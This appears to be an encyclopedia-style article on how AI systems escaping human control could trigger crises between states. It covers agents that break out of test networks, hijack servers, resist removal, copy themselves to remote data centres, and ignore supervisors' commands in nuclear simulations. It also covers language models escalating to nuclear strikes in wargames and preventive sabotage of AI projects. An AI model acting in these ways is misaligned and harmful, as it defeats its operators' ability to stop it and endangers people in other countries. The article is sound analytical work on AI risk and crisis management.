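# Loss of control over AI systems as a trigger for crises between states

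## What losing control of an AI system means, and how crises escalate

Loss of control over an AI system is one way artificial intelligence could bring governments into conflict. A system that its operators can no longer direct or stop may break into computers or disable a service in another country, whose government may take this for an attack. A government may also strike a rival's system before it becomes dangerous. Nobody has yet traced a war or an armed clash to either cause. The subject combines two fields that developed separately. AI safety research studies how developers lose control of their systems, while the study of escalation, which strategists developed during the Cold War, examines how limited confrontations between nuclear powers get worse.

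Most of the concern is about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, networks and accounts. An agent with credentials for a cloud service can keep acting after its operator notices that something is wrong.

### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives one of the two most widely backed definitions of loss of control. It limits the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This requires three things. The system needs capabilities such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It also needs a propensity to use them, either because someone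 told it to or because training left it with goals that conflict with its developers' intentions (known as misalignment). Finally, people have to deploy it where it can use those capabilities, for instance on a cloud platform with permission to run code and open accounts.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The report judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not account for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations.

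The other definition, from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, is much broader. It covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that includes a coding assistant that ignores an instruction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, tries to reconcile the two definitions by sorting events into degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four leading definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

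The lowest level on their scale is *deviation*, which does some harm and is easy to stop. For example, a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The playbook's example is a fictional scenario called CyberChain Reaction, in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and worldwide. Stix and colleagues mention a nuclear winter with a prolonged collapse of farming as a catastrophe on this scale. It would count as strict loss of control if an AI system outside human control had caused the nuclear war. Eight of the 12 scenarios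 were bounded and four were strict.

The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in losses. This is the inflation-adjusted level at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The paper acknowledges that cost is an imperfect proxy. It also uses the same estimate for severity and persistence, so the scale cannot distinguish a huge but short outage from a smaller one that nobody can end. A worse problem for relations between states is that the scale can understate how serious an incident looks to another government. If an agent spent an afternoon inside another country's missile-warning network and broke nothing, the losses would be close to zero and the incident would count as a deviation, though the government that found the agent there would hardly consider it so minor.

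Crisis planners therefore need a definition that depends on who can stop the system and that officials can apply during the event. Officials can only tell afterwards whether recovery was "extremely costly". Here, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. An uncontrolled agent, which many sources call "rogue AI", is an AI agent acting under nobody's effective control. A local malfunction, such as the deleted database, is a fault that stays within one system or operator and that ordinary measures such as shutdown or repair can end.

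### Authority over a system and control of it

Effective control is the practical ability to understand a system, redirect it and stop it in time. Formal control is the authority to do these things, and someone can have the authority without the ability. Military language makes a similar distinction between command and control. American participants in an unofficial US–China dialogue compiled Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), while their Chinese counterparts wrote their own. The American glossary describes command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. Control requires a working communication channel. If a general's link to a drone fails, the general still has command of it but can't control it.

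People can lack meaningful control over a system even when every link works. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, argues in Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that in many systems with a human nominally "in the loop", the person gives formal approval but has little real opportunity to intervene. The glossary's conditions for meaningful human control over weapons show what is missing. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the target and the context to judge whether the action is lawful, and be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for control. An officer who has eight seconds to approve a machine's target list meets none of these conditions in any useful sense.

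The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Annotation is very different from military command, so the experiment doesn't show how often officers would approve a bad target. But it is a reason to ask how much extra work an officer has to do to overrule an AI system.

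Saying of an AI system that "a human can always shut it down" describes formal control. The useful details for judging a plan are who that human is, what channel the order travels through, how long it takes, and whether it reaches every copy of the system.

### An agent at large, and a battle too fast to direct

People use "out of control" for two situations that call for different remedies.

One form of loss of control is a general-purpose agent that nobody can stop. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that, under pressure from competitors, hands much of its AI research to its newest model. Progress accelerates until the company can no longer control the process, and it has no working off switch. The safety team fears that the model will hack its way out of the secure research space and copy itself to a remote data centre. No government ordered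 any of this, and no armed force takes part in it.

The other is a military exchange that runs faster than commanders can direct it. Suppose two navies' automated defences react to each other's drones. Each system works as designed, and each admiral could switch his own off, but ten rounds pass before either staff has understood the first. The commanders lack time, and they may also be afraid to pause first because doing so would leave them exposed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) looks at lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. It lists unanticipated escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and the erosion of human oversight among their risks, none of which requires a machine that evades its operators.

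The Brookings glossary's entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" is broad enough to include two situations. In the first, governments cannot quickly halt a technical chain reaction. In the second, they cannot tell which of their own moves will escalate the crisis or whether the other side's moves are intentional, so they lose control of the crisis even though the AI systems may work as instructed throughout.

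The difference matters because the two governments' aims depend on the case. With an agent at large, both may well want it stopped, and each has a reason to share what it knows. In the naval exchange, each wants the other to stop first. The cases can overlap, for example if an uncontrolled agent gets into a military network, but a procedure written for one will not work for the other.

### Three ways to escalate

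Political scientists usually say a government is in an interstate crisis when it believes that its basic interests are threatened, that it has limited time to respond, and that fighting has become more likely. Because this definition depends on perception, one government can be in a crisis while the other believes it is dealing with a faulty server.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a study by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008) from the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The other side may not see that threshold. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), distinguishes vertical escalation, in which hostilities become more intense, from horizontal escalation, in which they spread to new places or domains, as when a state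 answers a cyber intrusion with a blockade. It also observes that escalation easily reinforces itself, because not losing becomes a goal in its own right once a crisis has begun.

In *deliberate* escalation, a government intensifies a conflict on purpose, to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. The United States did so in 1965 when it began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Morgan and colleagues see deterrence as the main remedy, which means persuading the adversary that it would lose more than it gained by escalating.

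*Inadvertent* escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect the other to see it as escalatory. In October 1950 American-led forces crossed into North Korea and pushed towards the Chinese border. Washington discounted Beijing's warnings, and China entered the war. The remedy for inadvertent escalation is to learn the other side's thresholds and state one's own.

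*Accidental* escalation follows from an event that nobody in authority intended. In August 1940 German planes bombed London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany then turned its air campaign on London. The study recommends guarding against such accidents by managing one's own forces well, with clear rules of engagement, training and discipline.

An uncontrolled agent that damages another country's systems is an accident in this sense, but most of the remedies fit it badly. Rules and discipline depend on forces that obey, and deterrence depends on governments that weigh consequences. The remaining remedy, the one for inadvertent escalation, is to make sure that the other government knows what has happened and how one will interpret its response.

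The historical record suggests that an AI accident would be unlikely to tip two countries into war by itself. Truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay on the website of MIT's Center for International Studies, and few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Morgan and colleagues treat it as almost axiomatic that people, rather than weapons, cause escalation. An uncontrolled AI agent is a partial exception, because it could take the first step without a human decision. But as long as humans authorise the use of force, leaders would still have to choose to go to war.

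### Why fear and haste make a crisis unstable

Simple arithmetic shows when leaders choose badly. Suppose a leader believes there is a probability *p* that a rival is about to attack. Let *S* be the loss from a war in which the rival strikes first, and *F* the loss from a war in which the leader does. If waiting does no harm when no attack comes, the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *S*. Striking first brings a certain loss of *F*, so it looks better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/*S*.

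If going first makes little difference, say *F* is 90 and *S* is 100, the leader has to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking makes sense. If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's weapons, *F* might fall to 30, and then the leader needs to be only just over 30 per cent sure. The rival can make the same calculation. Each side knows that the other is tempted to strike, which raises *p* for both, and two governments that would each prefer peace can end up deciding to attack. A crisis with this structure is unstable. Governments hope to preserve strategic stability, which the Brookings glossary describes as an impermanent state in which neither side has a rational incentive to use force first.

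Vulnerable weapons are the classic source of trouble. Morgan and colleagues give the example of new nuclear powers whose arsenals could not survive a first strike and who therefore feel "use-or-lose" pressure when threatened. Forces that can survive an attack and retaliate raise *F* back towards *S*.

The time available to a leader affects *p*. A leader with six hours can check a second sensor or telephone the rival, which lowers *p* if the alarm is false, but a leader with six minutes has to decide on the first estimate. An unexplained intrusion into a warning network looks like preparation for an attack and also casts doubt on the instruments that could show otherwise.

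Putting real numbers into this fraction would be a mistake. In *Understanding Escalation*, Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) derived 15 factors from the literature, six historical cases, emerging technologies, and Chinese and Russian writing, and concluded that no single number can express escalation risk. Their list is consistent with the arithmetic about where the danger lies. It includes threats to command and control and actions that look like preparation for a disarming strike. They also single out an urgent crisis atmosphere and the belief that one's existence is at stake as conditions that carry their own dangers.

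### Four phases of an AI-related military crisis

In the Brookings paper, Melanie Sisson, an American participant in the US–China dialogue, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Initiation is the source of the trouble, either a technical failure, such as an error in the AI model or a distorted signal, or a government's decision to use the system in a provocative way, knowingly or not. Action is what the AI-enabled platform does. Effect is the harm to people, infrastructure, forces or the environment. Response is how the harmed state reacts, from local repairs to retaliation.

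In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone patrols a disputed strait for state A, and its model mistakes a fishing fleet's radios for hostile radar (initiation). The drone starts jamming (action). The jamming blinds state B's coastal radar and cuts off a ferry's navigation signal, and the ferry runs aground (effect). B shoots the drone down and puts its air defences on alert (response). If those defences also rely on AI, they can fail too, and B's response becomes the initiation of a second round.

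B does not see the first phase. Sisson points out that states observe both technical failures and government decisions as actions by a platform, so jamming that A ordered looks the same from B's coast as jamming it never wanted. B has to make an attribution, a judgement about who or what caused the incident and on whose orders, but the evidence that would settle it is in A's logs. A's best opportunity therefore comes between the effect and B's response, before B has made up its mind.

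Sisson offers the model as an aid to discussion and does not claim that it can predict crises. She notes that no widely accepted method exists for estimating how probable such a crisis is. Both sources of initiation in the model are military, so it does not cover a private company's agent that strays into B's port systems. In his reply to Sisson, Sun suggests classifying risks by who or what set them off. His categories include government decisions, technical flaws and non-state interventions, and the last of these would cover the company's agent. A's government would still lack the advantage it had with the drone, because the company holds the logs and A's officials may learn what started the incident no sooner than B's do.

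## How lost control could turn into a confrontation between states

An AI agent loose in another country's port becomes an international problem when that country's government concludes that a rival sent it. An uncontrolled agent's intrusion can look like a state's cyberattack, or an agent can disrupt the networks that warn of nuclear attack. Automated weapons on two sides can react to each other faster than anyone can stop them. A government can also falsely blame its AI for something it did on purpose, which makes others less likely to believe a government that truthfully reports losing control. In all four cases, the crisis starts with something that has already happened, unlike a preventive attack, which is driven by fear of what a rival's AI may do later. Most of the evidence for these four routes comes from games and argument.

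### An intrusion that looks like a state's attack

Suppose a company in state A is testing an agent that finds flaws in software. The agent gets out of its test network and carries on with its task, collecting passwords and computing power wherever it can. It works through hijacked servers in several countries and ends up in the system that schedules cranes at a port in state B. It changes a database there and the cranes stop. The company knows something is wrong but can't find all the copies of the agent.

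In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists the attack among recent cases of lost control. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Both companies are based in the United States, so no foreign government had to guess who was behind it. If the agents had attacked a port in a rival country, then for a week afterwards even OpenAI could not have told that country's government who was responsible.

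B's investigators find stolen passwords, traffic from rented servers in a third country and a level of skill that they associate with intelligence services. They cannot tell from this whether anyone gave an order. States run deniable attack networks, as Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, and criminal hackers often operate from countries that protect and sometimes direct them. The lack of any trace of A's government therefore does little to clear A. Lohn also examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis. They include the difficulty of quick or exact attribution, which B faces here, and the difficulty of signalling intent, which limits A's ability to explain itself to B.

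B's officials might believe that A's government ordered the intrusion, that criminals whom A tolerates carried it out, or that nobody controls it. Their conclusion will depend heavily on circumstances unrelated to the code. If the two countries are arguing over an island and the port loads B's military supplies, a deliberate attack fits what the officials already think. Even an intruder that has only copied files can appear to be preparing an attack, because the same access often allows it to do damage.

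Suppose B publicly accuses A and has its cyber command break into the company's servers to shut the operation down. B regards this as a restrained reply. A's government, which may not have heard of the agent yet, sees a foreign military attacking one of its companies without provocation. The accident has now led to inadvertent escalation. A's own attempts to chase the agent through B's networks could make things worse, since B would see them as further intrusions.

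B has several chances to avoid this. B may remove the agent before it does much harm and treat the matter as a local security problem. A stopped crane doesn't force anyone to decide within minutes, so B can wait for better evidence. The list of victims may also help, because A's generals would be unlikely to plan a campaign that also hits A's own hospitals and random firms in neutral countries. The crisis becomes military only if B responds outside cyberspace, and Lohn examines the proposition that cyber conflict has not yet escalated that far. It is harder to say how leaders would act while the cause was still unknown, though *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Robot Insurgency" scenario run four times with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council.

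### A disturbance in a nuclear warning system

The same agent would be far more dangerous in a network that carries warnings of nuclear attack, and it could get there through other military networks. Armed forces are connecting their networks so that commanders can combine information from every domain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the American strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which relies on AI to organise and analyse the incoming information. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with the other networks. Each shared connection is another place where an intruder could affect nuclear warning or appear to be doing so.

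Suppose the agent starts running on a server that merges radar and satellite data for B. It uses the server only for computing power, but the extra load delays some messages and one radar feed drops out. B's duty officers see that they have lost part of their warning data and that an intruder is inside the network. They may take this for the start of an attack. If they are right, B has only minutes to decide how to respond, because a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive in well under half an hour.

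How alarming the disturbance looks depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. The standard rule for updating a probability is:

odds of attack after the disturbance = odds before it × *L*

Here *L* is how many times more likely such a disturbance is when an attack is coming than when none is. If *L* were 20, a number invented for illustration, the disturbance would raise leaders' estimate of the chance of attack from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent in a quiet month, and from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent during a confrontation. For a government with vulnerable missiles, striking first starts to look better when that estimate is just over 30 per cent, so during a confrontation an overloaded server would be enough to push it past the threshold.

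It helps if leaders know that uncontrolled agents are active. If such agents make harmless disturbances four times more common, *L* falls to 5 and the estimate during the confrontation falls to about 21 per cent. Real leaders don't have these numbers, but an officer who is sure that only the enemy could get into the network is in effect using a very high *L*.

B's leaders would probably raise the alert before they considered launching anything. They might disperse mobile missiles, send bombers into the air and give local commanders more freedom. A's satellites would detect this, and because A would know of no reason for it, A would have to consider that B might be about to strike first. An alert can also weaken control over the weapons. Kempkey and colleagues cite Scott Sagan's account of the rushed alerting of Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base during the Cuban missile crisis.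 Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could have launched them without authority.

Handing launch decisions to AI would remove the people who might still stop a launch. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race to build advanced AI would push governments to do this. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their word, especially weaker ones that were losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also warn that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. If an uncontrolled AI agent had compromised them instead, there would be no enemy behind the intrusion, so threats and concessions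 would not end it.

The main reason to doubt that this route would end in war is that so many false alarms have come to nothing. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious alarms in US warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and staff had to assess each one before ruling it out. Officers who are used to faulty sensors look for confirmation from an independent one. To mislead them, an agent would have to disrupt several separate systems at once, or the one point where their data are combined, and integrating networks creates more such points. The old alarms may also be a poor guide to this case, because a broken component is recognizable as a malfunction once someone finds it, while the stolen passwords and malicious code an agent leaves behind suggest that a person acted deliberately.

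### Automated weapons and the flash crash

A battle too fast for commanders to direct can start with something trivial. Suppose state A's unmanned boats are patrolling near state B's coast. One boat turns sharply to avoid debris, and B's automated battery classifies the turn as an attack run and fires. The other boats classify the shot as an attack on the group and fire at the battery, and a second battery joins in. A's log begins with an unprovoked shot, while B's begins with an attack run, so each staff infers that the other side attacked deliberately, and neither wants to be the first to stop.

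People often call this a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the US market regulators' joint report, a large investor used an automated program to sell a huge block of share-index futures in an already nervous market. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and, because they avoided holding large positions for long, sold them on to one another within seconds. Prices plunged within minutes. The unusual prices caused many other firms' systems to pause, which left even fewer buyers. Then a safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

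The comparison holds on one point, which is that most of the programs did what their owners had built them to do, and the trouble came from how they interacted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument about weapons, which could pass every test individually and still produce a catastrophe when they meet in combat. A state can't rule this out by testing only its own system, because the test leaves out how the rival's system would respond.

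The comparison with the market crash fails because a naval clash would be harder to end. The exchange could pause all traders at once, but no authority can do that to two navies. Nor can anyone reverse a sinking the way the exchanges cancelled trades. The crash was also largely over when prices recovered, whereas the deaths of sailors give both governments a reason to keep fighting after the machines have stopped.

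The comparison with markets also exaggerates how fast most fighting could be. Trades take fractions of a second, but missiles take minutes to arrive, ships take hours, and launchers run out of ammunition. A short automated clash that causes casualties and leaves leaders to decide how to respond seems more plausible than a war that machines both start and finish.

Cyber operations have fewer of these physical constraints to slow them down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of MonsterMind, a system for automatically detecting and blocking cyberattacks on American infrastructure. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing the system, which might one day also retaliate with no human involved. A stopped crane is manageable because B has time to investigate, and B would lose that time if it had such a system guarding its port.

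A fast conventional battle could also become nuclear because a government that expects to lose quickly may see a reason to turn to nuclear weapons early, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). The paper also discusses the opposite possibility, that autonomous systems could give a country more time and make nuclear use less likely.

### What happened when people played it out

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame on this problem. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies such as Japan had all fielded large numbers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Human players commanded the two sides and used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020.

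China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, but this had little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched. Next, China followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the blockade, and it failed.

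China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Nobody had died yet. The Japanese and American side judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

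RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The moves suggest that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The one-ship blockade made sense to an AI system, but nobody on the other side understood it, and China may have thought that sinking empty ships carried little risk. The first deaths came after people decided to tolerate no more.

RAND's analysis of who decides and who is at risk is probably the most useful part for a planner. Escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can stop and think, and losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing people. It is more likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But this left Japan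 and the United States reacting to China, which controlled when the conflict escalated. Anyone who advises keeping a human in the loop has to address commanders who believe they'll lose if they do so.

A game like this shows how a sequence of events could unfold, but not how often it would. Other players might have stopped at the cargo ship.

### What language models do in the same position

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military and foreign policy decisions for different nations, and another model generated the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, every model showed some initial escalation, the increases were sometimes sudden and hard to predict, and most models occasionally chose violent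 or nuclear actions, though peaceful ones were more common. They add that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, which involve loss of control as well as aggression.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a much longer experiment at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice for that turn. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

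| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. No scenario was played both with and without a deadline, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story. None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most accommodating move they made was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

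Payne also built in accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. According to the main text, both of the full nuclear wars attributed to GPT-5.2 started this way, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as choices. In one of them, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and the accident rule turned it into an all-out strike. Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat on that turn, which was close to what GPT-5.2 intended, but this didn't prevent the strike. An accident that makes a move somewhat more violent is survivable when the players have escalated little, but may not be when they are already close to all-out war.

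The percentages in the table are not estimates of what real governments would do. Every game had a winner, and one of the two states had a profile describing its leaders as tolerant of risk, which may have encouraged aggression. The models also had no colleagues who might object and no cities at risk. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models and national security experts played the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and they reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed but not to meaningful differences between opponents.

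Human players have institutional knowledge, unspoken professional beliefs and attitudes to risk formed over a career that a prompt doesn't supply, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. The essay also points out that there has been no nuclear war between states. Nobody can therefore check wargames about one against a real case, whether the players are human or AI. A September 2026 essay in the same publication argues that researchers should run games many times under controlled conditions, with AI players they have calibrated.

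Simulations can test how a language model performs as an adviser. A defence ministry that plans to have a model draft options in a crisis should want to know whether it ever suggests concessions and whether a deadline completely changes its advice. Developers have since replaced all three models in Payne's games, so the ministry would have to repeat the tests on the version it uses. It would also have to study the staff who receive the advice, because they would decide whether to follow it, whereas the models in Payne's games acted on their own decisions.

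### A false claim that the AI did it

In the remaining route, a state lies about having lost control. During a dispute, A's cyber command disables a ground station that controls B's satellites. A then apologizes and says that an experimental agent got loose. B can't check this because A holds the logs. If B believes the statement, A has got what it wanted with few consequences and has learned that the excuse works. If B later finds out that someone ordered the attack, it will be much less willing to believe the next such claim, even from a different government.

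The harm comes with the next real accident, when an honest government calls at once to say that it has lost control of a system and is trying to stop it. B thinks the call is meant to delay its response and goes ahead with its retaliation.

A short formula shows how quickly the excuse wears out. Let *a* be the share of such incidents that are real accidents, and *c* the share of deliberate attacks that governments pass off as accidents. If honest governments always own up, the probability that a claim is true is:

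*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*)

Suppose half of the incidents are real accidents and the rest are deliberate attacks. If governments falsely call a fifth of their deliberate attacks accidents, a claim of accident is true 83 per cent of the time. If they do so for four-fifths, it is true 56 per cent of the time. If they always lie, it is true 50 per cent of the time, which is what B would have believed without the phone call.

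No government is publicly known to have tried this with an AI system, but states have long used armed groups for the same purpose. Kempkey and colleagues describe how proxies let a government pursue limited aims while denying responsibility, as Russia did in the Donbas from 2014 to 2022. Blaming an AI agent would be cheaper, since A wouldn't need to arm or pay anyone.

However, Kempkey and colleagues observe that the proxy war in the Donbas stayed below the level of direct conflict between great powers, and that serious escalation followed when Russia gave up the pretence in February 2022. B might accept a story it doubts to avoid having to retaliate. A lie could therefore calm one crisis but make a later one more dangerous.

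One of Payne's games gives a small example of a player's statements losing credibility. GPT-5.2 announced a much more aggressive move than it then made. Gemini noted the pattern of mismatches between GPT-5.2's statements and its moves, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule raised to full nuclear war.

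An honest government can make its claim to have lost control more believable by taking steps a liar would be reluctant to take, such as opening its logs, letting B's experts watch the shutdown and paying for the damage. B could also discourage false claims by holding A responsible for its AI systems whether or not anyone gave an order, but this would give honest governments less reason to come forward quickly, when their information is most useful.

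### When conflict causes the loss of control

Conflict can also make loss of control more likely. Kempkey and colleagues examine this for wars other than those between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and fights with armed groups. They consider this the most speculative part of their study and assign it no probabilities.

Part of the argument is that war makes governments hasty. Checking that an AI system behaves as intended takes time and money, and a government that may lose a city this month has a reason to skip the checks. Armies may also give their systems more access and freedom than they would in peacetime. In a long war, a weak state may run short of competent officials and let AI systems take over intelligence, coordination and even command decisions. Each time it does so, fewer people remain who understand the work well enough to notice a mistake or overrule the system,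 so a minister may keep formal authority but lose effective control.

War also makes a failure harder to find and end. Systems belonging to several armies and militias can interact in ways that no single operator sees. Outsiders may lack reliable information from the war zone, or be unable to tell whether an AI system or a person caused an incident. Even when they know an AI system was responsible, there may be nobody who has the legal right to inspect it or switch it off and can reach it safely. For example, if a militia's agent were running on a server in a contested city, a foreign government that wanted it stopped might have nobody to contact.

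Kempkey and colleagues give several good reasons to think that the effect is small. Commanders whose lives depend on their equipment may prefer systems that behave predictably, and politicians who approve a system suffer politically if it fails seriously in wartime. Developers may find ways to make systems safe without making them slower or weaker. AI could strengthen a struggling administration by improving its records and reducing corruption, and satellite images and open-source investigation are making war zones easier to observe. It's also unclear whether these wars add much to the pressure that ordinary competition in AI already creates. The effect arises only if the parties to such wars can get very capable systems, perhaps by downloading openly released ones.

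If the effect is real, it could also lead to confrontation. An autonomous weapon that a government rushed into a proxy war could mistake a great power's ship for a target. Dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to working communication channels, hours to decide, some distance between the great powers and their proxies, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. They doubt these safeguards would hold up as well in a war between automated systems, though they think the overall increase in risk may be small.

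## Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

A government may attack a rival's AI project before the AI has done any harm. Suppose state B's intelligence service learns that a company in state A is about to let its AI systems take over most of the research on their successors. No system has escaped, and A's officials insist that the company has the work under control. But B's leaders think the company could end up with a system that nobody can stop and that would harm B. They also think it would be too late to act by the time anyone could prove this, so they ask what it would take to stop the project now.

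An attack on a rival's AI project would be preventive, because the danger lies in the future. A pre-emptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes its enemy is about to strike. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually isn't. He concentrates on preventive attack over other ways a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to conflict because it seems most closely linked to governments' decisions about AI policy. AGI roughly means AI that outperforms people at a broad range of complex tasks.

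No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project for fear that the AI would escape control. Governments have, however, attacked or considered attacking rivals' nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Both precedents come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. The paper calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could use nuclear weapons without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper is mainly about superintelligence,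 meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two dangers for B, the state that is behind. If A loses control of a superintelligent system, B's survival is at risk along with everyone else's. If A keeps control, B's survival is still at risk, because A could use the system to develop weapons that overwhelm B's defences or disable its nuclear deterrent. B therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects A to keep control.

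*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses most on the danger of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation without human help. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. The paper describes loss of control as highly likely if a recursion runs at full speed. It also warns that officials would accept a risk of more than 10 per cent if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

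The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder that starts with spying and ends with open hostilities.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
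| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, because hackers or coerced insiders could ruin a training run more quietly.

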